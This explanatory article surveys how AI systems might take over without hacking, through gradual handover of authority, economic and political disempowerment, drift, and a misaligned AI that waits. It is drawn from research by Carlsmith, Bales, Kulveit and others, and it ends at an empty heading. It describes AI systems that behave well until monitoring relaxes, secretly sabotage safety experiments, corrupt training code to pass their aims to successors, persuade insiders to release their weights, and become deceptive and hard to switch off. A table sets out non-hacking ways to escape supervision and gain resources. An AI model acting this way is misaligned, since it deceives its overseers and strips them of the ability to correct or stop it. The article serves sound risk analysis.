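# AI takeover without hacking

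## What is an AI takeover, and what is hacking supposed to contribute to it?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain so much power over the world that people can no longer overrule them. Most of the worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any aim, so a capable misaligned AI might seek them and resist people who tried to stop it.

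Accounts of how an AI takeover could succeed often start with a cyberattack, in which the AI breaks out of the computers that confine it, steals what it needs and seizes machines. But companies, politicians and churches have gained power without hacking, and perhaps an AI could too. People might hand it authority through ordinary use. It might grow rich legally, persuade people, find human allies, or benefit from conflicts between people. If one of these routes works on its own, good computer security would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

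Nobody knows how likely an AI takeover is, and informed guesses differ widely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, says that some specialists find such outcomes implausible while others think even human extinction is possible. It uses the related term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared existing definitions of that term and found them too varied to yield a common one.

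### What people would lose

Disempowerment is a broader idea than takeover. It means that people lose the ability to steer their collective future, whether or not any AI planned it. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government with no coordinated seizure of power, or through a small group of people who use AI to dominate everyone else. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) sets such cases aside and reserves the word "takeover" for AI systems that actively seize power. The definition above is a little wider, since it also includes cases where people put an AI in charge of an economy and an army and later find that they cannot remove it.

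Bales asks why people should end up with less power if AI systems acquire a great deal of it, a question that gets too little attention. Bales thinks the view that more power for one party means less for another confuses two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while power-to is the capacity to do things. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. The usual argument for AI power-seeking, the instrumental convergence thesis, is also about power-to. It holds that many different goals give an agent reason to acquire the same useful things. Concluding that people will become powerless because AI will become powerful therefore requires a further premise.

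Bales describes two ways an AI's power-to could lead to losses for humanity. The AI might use it to gain power over people, because their labour is useful to it or because they might switch it off. Or it might take so many resources that people go short, without trying to control anyone. The resulting losses can be of three kinds. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement, which comes closest to disempowerment as defined above, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchised people could still live comfortably. Bales imagines them keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy.

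Bales ends with ten claims that would have to hold for AI's gain to become humanity's loss. Four concern goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will reach far into the future and over large scales, people will not control those goals well enough, and seeking power will serve those goals. Three concern the AI systems' position: they will be far more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The last three concern circumstances. There must be a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their work or fear from their resistance. Force must serve the AI better than peaceful cooperation. And the AI must gain power in settings where others lose power as a result.

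Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten claims to be true, and would not be guaranteed even if they were. Bales thinks the case is fairly strong if one grants the extreme versions of these claims, but finds the arguments for those versions speculative and leaves the matter unsettled.

The list does not include hacking, though hacking could be one of the "relevant tasks". The claim that comes closest to explaining how an AI first gains power is that people give it power. One can therefore state the core of the worry without mentioning a cyberattack. This doesn't show that an AI could take over without hacking, since Bales mostly assumes that AI systems acquire power and asks what would follow.

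### Hacking and its borders

Hacking, or cyberattack, means gaining access to or control of a computer system beyond what its owner granted. Cyber offence is the ability to do this to defended systems. Two kinds of case are borderline, and much depends on whether we count them as hacking.

One is misuse of granted access, which means using permissions one properly holds against the interests of the people who gave them. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* recounts how a Georgia police officer ran a licence-plate search for money on a department computer system the officer was allowed to use. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that such conduct does not "exceed authorized access" under the US computer-crime statute. The law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue*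 (2021) describes the court's approach as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that the test is whether that part of the system is open to the user, regardless of motive.

The court interpreted only one clause of one statute, and a corrupt search can still break other rules. The distinction is still useful for AI. Suppose a company lets an AI agent approve payments to suppliers. If the agent favours suppliers that serve its own hidden aim, it misuses access it was granted, whereas if it rewrites its own permissions to reach the payroll, it hacks. Patching the software may prevent the hacking but not the misuse, which the company would have to address by giving the agent less access or monitoring it more closely.

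Tricking a person into opening a system is harder to classify. The forum post *How important is AI hacking as LLMs advance* counts phishing sites and fake accounts as hacking. By the definition, it depends on what access the owner granted. An employee who types a password into a fake login page lets in someone the employer never authorized, so this is hacking, even though the skill involved is closer to a con artist's. If an AI instead talks the company's owner into giving it an administrator's account, that is persuasion, even if the AI lied to get it. The distinction is a bit uncomfortable because both use the same skill at lying. Anyone who predicts that cyber offence will prove hard should therefore say whether the prediction covers tricking employees.

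### The jobs that hacking does

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help a misaligned AI get power: enhancing its own capabilities, secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, new technology, coordination among AI systems, and destructive capacity. He does not give hacking a special rank. He claims that several other routes "proceed more smoothly" for an AI that can hack very easily, and that its skill matters relative to the defences of its own time. Under other factors, hacking or theft appears as one option among several. For example, an AI could get computing power by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing. Carlsmith adds that an AI's central route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

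The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has a shorter list of seven techniques, written around 2022. They are hacking, gaining money, persuading or coercing people, gaining broader social influence, developing technology, scaling up the AI's own capabilities, and developing destructive capacity. Hacking comes first and could help with several of the others. An AI could steal money by hacking, deceive people more easily once it has hacked the systems that monitor it, or threaten destruction with hacked military systems. The article's examples are all hacks by humans. Thieves took $624 million from the Ronin cryptocurrency network and nobody noticed for six days. The Stuxnet virus wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no internet connection, and a Russian hack caused blackouts in Ukraine. The article then makes a much larger claim, that a highly advanced AI could probably hack almost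 any system on Earth.

Part of that forecast has already come true. According to Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, AI models can now break into networks, steal data and destroy systems with little detailed direction. This is still short of being able to hack almost anything.

Taken together, arguments of this kind give hacking six jobs. Each has at least one possible substitute.

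| Job | What hacking would do | What might do the job without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping supervision | Disable or falsify the software that monitors the AI | Behave well until people relax the monitoring, or work where there is little of it |
| Getting money and computing power | Steal funds and run on other people's servers | Sell services, invest, win over rich backers, rent or buy servers |
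| Copying the AI elsewhere | Steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and plant them on outside machines | Persuade someone with access to copy or release them |
| Spying | Read private files and messages | Read what users hand over in ordinary work, or pay informants |
| Disabling rivals | Crash their power, banking or AI systems | Lobby against them, outcompete them, or set them against one another |
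| Controlling machines | Seize drones, robots and factories already in use | Get owners to put the AI in charge, or pay people to build new ones |

The substitutes for hacking are not equally good. Hacking looks especially valuable for escaping supervision, and the researcher Carl Shulman has made subverting supervision software central to an account of takeover. An AI may not need to hack to copy itself, since people might set it loose on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems among the ways control could fail. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which is about human plotters, describes how AI could either hack robots already in the field or, without hacking, speed up the development of new autonomous weapons with no human workers to blow the whistle.

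Most entries in the right-hand column require somebody's consent, or at least their inattention, while a hack may require only a software flaw. The forum post's author searches Carlsmith's catalogue for takeovers without hacking, and can imagine one that works by social influence alone, through steering research and swaying votes. But the author gives up on finding a way to stay secret without hacking, reasoning that hidden activity probably involves fake accounts and money laundering "and thus hacking of some sort". Money laundering doesn't require a break-in, though. Some of hacking's apparent importance comes from using the word for anything illicit done on a computer.

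### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

Three claims about AI systems' ability to hack well-defended targets often appear together. The first is that this ability is necessary for AI systems to take over. The second is that it is sufficient to bring a takeover about. The third and weakest is that it helps, either by making a takeover happen sooner or by making one possible for less capable AI systems.

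One believable route to takeover without hacking would refute the claim that hacking is necessary, a claim that neither Carlsmith nor 80,000 Hours makes. The claim that hacking is sufficient gets some support from imagining an AI that can hack almost everything, but Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges without giving its makers control of Iran. A reader commenting on the 80,000 Hours article argues that once people discover a hostile AI, the problem becomes a conventional war. The commenter's reasons are that the AI needs electricity to live and people do not, and that nearly all military equipment still has manual parts, though the commenter allows that this may change. Whether hacking is sufficient therefore depends on how much of the world runs on machines that no person can override, which people decide when they automate.

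Carlsmith's phrase "more smoothly" supports only the claim that hacking would help an AI take over. Building a profitable business takes time and creates financial records that people can inspect, while a theft by hacking can be over in minutes. An AI that could never run such a business might also still find a vulnerability in someone's software. News that AI systems hack well is therefore good evidence that hacking would help, but hardly any evidence that a takeover requires it.

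### Five questions for any route

It helps to judge every route to takeover, with or without hacking, by the same five questions: what the AI must be able to do, what people must do, how visible the process is, whether people can reverse it, and whether it ends in hard power, the ability to compel or resist by physical force.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven abilities that bear on loss of control: acting autonomously on plans, deception, inferring what people think, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying and adapting itself. Hacking has no entry of its own, but the report later discusses offensive abilities as a way to stop others from regaining control. According to the report, abilities are not enough. An AI must also tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it access and opportunity.

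Visibility matters because, as Carlsmith notes, seeking power is harder once people have noticed and are trying to stop it. But people also have to recognise what they see as a threat, and a fast-growing company alarms almost nobody even though it is in plain view.

Many stories about lost control leave out whether people could regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet that standard, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, similarly describe a scale on which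 a "bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still interrupt fairly easily, and a "strict" one does severe harm that they can't.

Hard power is on the list because people who command police and soldiers can in principle take back property, close data centres and cancel contracts. A takeover may not require it. Bales points out that force invites retaliation, including from any AI systems people still control, so an AI might do better by trading. But anyone who argues that an AI could take over without hard power has to explain why the people who still have it would let the AI keep its position.

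Suppose an AI carries out the Ronin theft. It has to fool an employee and use that employee's access to get the keys that approve withdrawals. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, reported that the real thieves got in this way, by spear-phishing (sending a deceptive message aimed at a particular person). The AI needs nothing else from people, and the theft goes unnoticed for six days. Once it is discovered, governments can hunt for the culprit and shut down its servers, whether or not the owners get their money back, because having stolen cryptocurrency does not prevent a police raid. To get any further, the AI would have to turn the money into something that people could not take away, and that step might not involve hacking.

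## Would people give AI systems authority without being forced?

In a handover, people choose to transfer decisions and resources to AI systems, usually a step at a time, so nobody has to break into anything. If the owner of some money puts an AI in charge of it, the AI doesn't have to keep it away from people who want it back, as a thief would. But a handover requires people to keep going along with it until they have given away a great deal.

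### How a decision passes to an AI

Suppose a clerk approves invoices for a firm. The firm buys an AI that recommends which invoices to pay, and for the first year the clerk checks every recommendation. The AI turns out to be better at the job than the clerk. From then on, the checks pay for themselves only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk catches, *L* is what a mistake costs the firm, and *c* is what a check costs. Take some made-up numbers. If the AI gets one invoice in 50 wrong, the clerk catches half of the mistakes, and each mistake costs $1,000, then checking saves $10 per invoice. At $5 a check, that is money well spent. If the AI improves to one mistake in 200, checking saves only $2.50 and still costs $5.

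The other terms tend to push in the same direction. A better AI's remaining mistakes are harder for a clerk to spot, so *d* falls. And *c* includes delay, since an AI that could clear the day's invoices in a minute has to wait for a clerk who needs until evening. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes the same point about a whole economy. It argues that once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, human decisions become a severe bottleneck on growth, and somebody will eventually take the opportunity to remove it, even if everyone else holds back.

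Competition puts pressure even on firms that would rather keep checking AI decisions, because a firm that pays for checks it no longer needs has higher costs than a rival that has stopped. Growiec and Prettner expect that many firms would like to keep some discretion but that cut-throat competition will force them to give it up. They think the pressure may be strongest in military applications, where AI already helps identify targets and steer drones.

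*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical scenario in which companies gradually give AI systems more authority. Overseers check AI outputs carefully at first, but after months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies drop the checks to be more efficient. They also start giving vaguer instructions. A company whose AI has spent a year making good advertisements from detailed descriptions might just ask it for a new campaign based on past successes. The AI needs more resources for such an open-ended job, so the company may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire.

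People may hand authority to an AI system without changing the organisation chart. A manager who signs 500 of its recommendations a day, and hasn't rejected one in months, still has formal authority but exercises very little of it.

This process is strongest where mistakes are frequent, do little damage and show up quickly, because the firm can then learn the AI's error rate and stop worrying. Where one mistake could kill hundreds of people, *L* is so large that checking is worthwhile even when the AI almost never errs. Regulators can also require a human check whether or not the firm finds it worthwhile. But *L* counts only what the firm itself loses. If a mistake hurts somebody else, or takes ten years to show, the firm has little reason to look for it unless the law gives it one.

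### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when AI replaces people across all the large systems that society depends on, rather than in a single firm. According to the paper, these systems serve people partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice. The systems have also always needed people to run them, which has kept them roughly in line with human interests without anyone having to enforce it. AI could weaken both explicit control and this dependence on people.

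Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms stop paying those wages. People who live on wages then also lose most of their influence as customers, and more of the economy can consist of firms and AI systems supplying one another.

The argument about culture is less obvious. People have always made culture and passed it on, so beliefs that left their followers dead or unable to work had trouble lasting. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and the economy no longer needs human workers, a belief can ruin its followers without harming the economy. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this a great point but rejects much of the rest.

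States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated, and to worry when they strike. That reason becomes much weaker if the government taxes AI companies instead and uses AI for its administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep making decisions in name, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and interpret existing ones. Officials might come to see human judgement as inefficient or as a security risk.

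A loss of human influence in one of these systems can spread to the others because people normally use each system to correct failures in the others. When workers lose out in the economy, they can vote for redistribution. If the government ignores them, they can campaign to change public opinion. But if the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it has a strong incentive not to upset them. If those companies also pay for AI-made material that fills the media, the workers' campaign has to compete with it for attention. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that human influence could shrink until the loss is effectively irreversible.

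In this argument, an AI could follow its instructions faithfully at every step if they came from an institution that no longer had much reason to care about people. The argument doesn't involve hacking or require any AI to want power.

### Drift, and an AI that waits

Handing authority to AI systems could lead to an AI takeover in two ways. The first is drift, in which people lose control through many separate decisions to delegate, without any AI planning it. In the second, a misaligned AI deliberately behaves well while it waits for a chance to take over.

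Kulveit and colleagues describe drift, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano did earlier. Christiano's version depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, it can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. In his account, AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society keeps getting better at producing things like reported satisfaction and the appearance of prosperity. People notice that something is wrong and correct the measures, until the system becomes too complicated to fix. Countries that try to slow down fall behind.

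At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a world that relies on AI systems it can't really understand, where "without a drop of malevolence from anyone, society can just veer off" (The Washington Times, 2025). This was the last of his three "scary categories" of AI risk. He said people were working to prevent the other two, misuse by bad actors and a rogue AI.

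For drift to end in takeover, AI has to be good enough to replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage, including decision-making. Competition has to stay strong enough that those who hold back from using AI lose. The AI systems, or the institutions that run them, must serve something other than what people want. And people have to fail for years to agree on a way out, even though they can see at least part of what is happening.

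A scenario in which the AI waits requires fewer assumptions about society and more about the AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in early 2025 that this may be the most plausible takeover story. In it, the AI systems do nothing aggressive. They cure diseases and build up industry, and people congratulate themselves on having avoided misalignment while a few safety researchers look on uneasily. Meanwhile, the AI systems secretly sabotage the experiments that would have exposed them. They might never need to act openly, and would do so only once people had become an obstacle and the AI systems' advantage was overwhelming. By then, that advantage might include control of armies.

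This exposes a flaw in the calculation about the clerk. The firm estimated *p* from the AI's record, which makes sense if mistakes are accidents. But a waiting AI keeps a good record because it expects to gain from one, so the record is weak evidence of what the AI would do once it no longer needed one. A trustworthy AI and a patient, misaligned one would both produce the five clean years that persuade people to stop checking.

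Companies replace their models, so an AI that waits too long may be replaced by one with different aims. Greenblatt lists this among the reasons an AI might strike early, along with impatience, worry about rival AI systems, and the possibility that people get better at safety. If the company uses the AI to help build its next model, the AI could shape its successors' training so that they share its aims. Corrupting training code it was assigned to write would be a misuse of granted access, though some other ways of tampering would be hacking.

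| | Drift | An AI that waits |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must be able to do | Replace people at most work and most decisions | All of that, plus hide its aims for years and carry them over to its successors |
| What people must do | Keep delegating, and fail to agree on limits | Keep delegating, and trust a good record |
| What people could see | Nearly all of it, though each step looks like an improvement | The delegation, but not the purpose |
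| Whether hard power matters | Only if people try to reverse the process by force | The AI holds it, or could get it, before it acts openly |

Hendrycks describes a process that blurs this distinction, beginning as drift and producing AI systems that seek power. He argues that AI systems will differ and that companies will copy the ones that do best. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better and spread. Over many rounds of copying, Hendrycks expects the remaining systems to be deceptive, hard to switch off and inclined to gather influence, without any developer intending it. A careful company can build a well-behaved AI and still lose its market to a careless competitor. The argument depends on buyers and regulators being bad at spotting deceptive systems, since competition would otherwise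 eliminate them.

Christiano has also said that he expects the problem of easily measured goals to become locked in mainly through misaligned power-seeking. On that view, drift creates the problem, but people could probably recover from it unless an AI with its own aims prevented them.

### How much authority has moved?

AI adoption is easier to measure than the authority people give AI systems. A person who asks an AI to draft a letter and then reads it has adopted AI but delegated almost nothing. The extent of handover depends on how many decisions take effect without a person seriously considering them, and how important those decisions are.

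Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026 and is speeding up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The figure doesn't show who decided what to build, how closely anybody read the code, or who could stop a release. People can decide what gets built without writing the code themselves. But reading code takes time, so a company where AI writes nearly everything has a very large *c* if it wants people to check it all. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would also have the most reason to work on the code that trains the next model.

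Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do a lot between human instructions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a hacker who used AI agents in October to breach more than a hundred company websites, and an attack in July by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents. The hacker chose to delegate the work, but nobody had authorized the July attack. It shows how far agents can get when supervision fails, and is little evidence of how much authority people would willingly give them.

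The evidence on armed forces mostly concerns the tasks AI systems perform, rather than the authority they hold. Growiec and Prettner mention finding targets and steering drones. These are serious jobs, but an officer may still decide whether to fire. As with the clerk, how much control that gives the officer depends on how much time the officer has to decide and how often the officer disagrees with the machine.

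According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat on February 27, 2026, and barred it from government contracts because the company would not allow its product to be used for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. *AI and Its Discontents* also reports that rivals including OpenAI quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not. The dispute was over which uses to permit, and doesn't show that any weapon now chooses its own targets. But if the account is right, a supplier that insisted on keeping people in charge lost business to others, as the competitive argument predicts. The case is unusual because the customer was a government, which people might expect to set limits on everyone else.

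None of this comes close to measuring authority. A good measure would record how often people overrule AI recommendations, how long they spend on each, and what happens when they refuse. Even then, a low rate of overruling would be ambiguous, since people rarely overrule an adviser who is usually right.

### The dispute of November 2026

Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25, 2026) that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. Once an AI has been shown to prevent more deaths than a person would, refusing to let it decide starts to look irrational, or even unethical.

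Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

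Rivals had already been distancing themselves from the idea of handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Castro reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the reporting had confused an AI that governs society with an AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He added that people may have to slow or stop automation in some cases, such as when AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human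 control without changing what their companies build. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is real, and few people would say that a taxi passenger has given up self-government. It is harder to apply to intermediate cases, such as an AI that runs a research programme, which is completing a task but also deciding what people will work on. The gradual disempowerment argument depends only on people handing over tasks of this kind, and doesn't require anyone to vote for government by AI. Amodei's remark about weapons follows the same reasoning as the argument about the firms, since a country that would rather keep people in the loop may stop doing so once its adversary does.

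In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) writes that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Williams also relays an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is an outsider's impression and is not based on a survey. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before writing *Handing over humanity* (2026), and often heard something closer to resignation than to support. One person who builds AI at a large lab said that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he couldn't see any other and it was better than everyone dying.

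Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October lecture at Harvard that the industry shares a "silent consensus" about AI taking over the direction of society, because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson. He later published the lecture as a personal view. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) urges people to reject that consensus.

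The dispute is evidence about attitudes in a small, influential group, and much of that evidence comes from unnamed sources. It doesn't show that anyone has given AI systems new authority, but it weakens the hope that the people who build them would all automatically refuse to. Resignation is enough for competition to lead firms to delegate, because a firm that thinks delegation is inevitable has no reason to be the last to do it.

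The wider public may be a stronger check on giving AI systems authority. Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular outside the AI world, and every executive in the dispute who commented on the record about handing society over to AI opposed it. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But that poll was about data centres rather than AI authority, and 77% of respondents were worried about electricity prices. Someone who opposes a local data centre could still let an AI do their taxes.

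### Would owners and voters keep control?

The most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. It accepts that people may lose their wages, but argues that the income from machines' work goes by default to the machines' owners, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, anyone could make more AI systems by building more computers, and the competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. The paper sketches a scheme in which the state gives everyone some capital, makes them invest it and lets them spend only the returns, so that their income no longer depends on the state's generosity each year.

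On this view, if people own nearly everything, they will also decide what culture gets made, because they are the customers. Some will fall for AI-made material that is bad for them, but they will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are doing well. Voters could each have an AI that represents their political interests and reads the legislation they don't have time to read.

For top leaders, the objection is that they are few enough to coordinate, since a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems tell them the truth, they will learn that they are about to lose control and will have an overwhelming interest in making a deal. On this view, nothing obvious would stop them. Economic competition doesn't force an owner to let an AI own the business, and because the leaders deal with each other repeatedly, cooperation can benefit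 all of them.

The author therefore expects extreme concentration of power, in which most people lose their influence and a few keep it. The author thinks this outcome and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing control even though AI does what its developers intend. That ratio is a guess from rough notes, but the argument is good. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Most people would be disempowered in such a world, but it would not be an AI takeover, because some people could still overrule the AI.

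Owning shares in a company protects people only while the state sides with them, because a share is a claim that courts and police enforce. People can also keep formal power after losing real power. British governments still act in the King's name, although he doesn't make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues could add that most powerful AI systems will work for companies and ministries, not for individuals. An AI that serves a ministry perfectly will protect the ministry's interests, which may differ from those of any person in it.

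A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that the whole problem would be solved by "corrigibility", which means that an AI lets people correct it. Corrigibility would certainly help, but somebody still has to make the corrections, and a company that is winning because of what its AI does may not want to.

The critic also thinks people will have time to respond, because drift is slow, they will understand it much better once it has begun, and they can use AI to help. They may even be right to hand over a great deal of authority, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that truly shared their aims could look after their interests better than they do. Whether a late response would work depends on what people can still do without the AI by then.

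The author then tries to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, power is spread among about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, instead of a handful of leaders who can meet in one room. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that deliver bad news. People come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, partly because the belief excuses what they are already doing. Rival governments can't make a deal because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own, so neither AI can vouch for the other. In the end, people get less than 1% of the economy's value, and the rest goes to whatever the AI systems happen to want. The author finds this more convincing than expected but still thinks cultural change on that scale is unlikely. Cultures often change radically because an older generation dies off, which the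 author doesn't expect to happen here. The author also expects power to be in fewer hands than the scenario assumes, which would make a deal easier.

Another objection applies specifically to drift, which seems to need AI systems that are somewhat misaligned, but not so badly that they seek power. The critic doubts that this middle state would last. Companies will set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems are mostly honest, they should make each generation better aligned than the last. If they aren't, they may sabotage the work while pretending to help, and then people are dealing with an AI that waits rather than with drift.

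The criticism is also least reassuring here, because the truthful advisers, political representatives and investment managers that would protect people from drift are themselves AI systems that people have to trust. The author suggests that a human owner could keep up with the competition by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight. If the AI is aligned, that owner stays rich and can change the arrangement at any time, but a misaligned AI could produce the same account statements for years.

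## Could people take the authority back?

The main objection to the idea that a handover could end in a takeover is that people who give an AI authority by choice can presumably withdraw it, as a client can dismiss a fund manager or a minister can cancel a contract. To do so, people would have to notice a problem, and those whose consent is needed would have to agree that it is serious enough to act on. They would also need the legal right and the technical means to stop the system, and they would have to be able to manage without it.

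### Why people might leave the switch alone

*Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that people could physically switch an AI off, but argues that this is a poor guide to whether they will. Hackers could likewise choose not to attack a bank, but few security consultants would tell the bank to count on it. MIRI's main aim is to persuade humanity to stop building more powerful AI before it becomes too powerful to control, though the essay is part of a series whose pieces represent only their authors' views.

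In the essay's example, two investment firms use equally good AI systems for day trading. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, asks the AI to explain itself, and runs tests when the explanation is unclear. The other just follows the AI's recommendations. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

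The clerk's employer faced the same competitive pressure, but the essay adds that the checking team may eventually be unable to do its job. A dog with an upset stomach could not work out why the cure involves scalpels made of German steel and microscopes designed in Japan. A very capable AI's plan for curing cancer might look just as strange to people. If so, people who wanted to take back only the bad decisions would have trouble identifying them.

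The essay also predicts that the most dangerous AI will be one people already rely on. A system that could threaten humanity would probably be the most capable one around, and people tend to connect the most capable system to anything that makes money or saves lives. This is less certain if many models share the work, which the essay says is possible.

Once people rely on a system, they come to expect its performance. In 2016 Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and people soon budget for a saving like that. The essay gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, brings in AI, and then saves 200. Anyone who proposes removing the AI is then proposing to let 100 more patients die every week, even though the hospital would only return to results that everyone recently accepted.

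Some arithmetic shows how this affects the decision. Let *q* be the chance that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do if it is, and *R* the cost of removing it. Removal is worthwhile if

*q* × *H* > *R*

Suppose the hospital needs ten weeks to replace its AI, so that removing it would lead to 1,000 deaths, while keeping a dangerous AI would lead to 20,000. The hospital should remove the AI if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. If the doctors who knew how to work without AI have retired, the hospital would save only 50 patients a week during the gap. Removal would then lead to 1,500 deaths, and the threshold would rise to 7.5%. If the doctors are still there and another supplier can step in within a week, the threshold drops to 0.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the evidence they need before removing it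 makes sense.

If the possible harm is the permanent loss of human control, *H* is so large that even a small *q* would justify a very expensive removal. So cost alone can't explain why people would fail to act. They would also have to disagree about *q*, and the essay's argument depends mainly on this disagreement. Coordinated action needs a shared belief in the threat, but according to the essay, there is no authority that both left and right would listen to, and there are no experts whom leaders in the West, Russia and China would all trust.

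MIRI's essay uses the death of Thomas Edison in 1931 as its historical example. It says the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power in the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and put lives at risk, and President Hoover eventually led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The shutdown was abandoned even though it required no belief in a threat and no cooperation from other countries.

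If the account is right, Americans already depended heavily on electricity, but the episode is weak evidence of what people would do in an emergency. A tribute does little good, so even modest harm was reason enough to drop it, and the critics were probably right. The essay concedes that honouring a pioneer motivates people less than a real threat would, and turns to two blackouts. By its figures, the 2003 New York blackout lasted 29 hours and killed as many as 90 people, and the 2021 Texas grid failure killed about 700. Anyone who wanted to cause a similar blackout deliberately would meet organised opposition. A planned shutdown should do less damage than a sudden one, since hospitals could prepare, but it would also give opponents time to organise.

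### When people stopped AI in 2026

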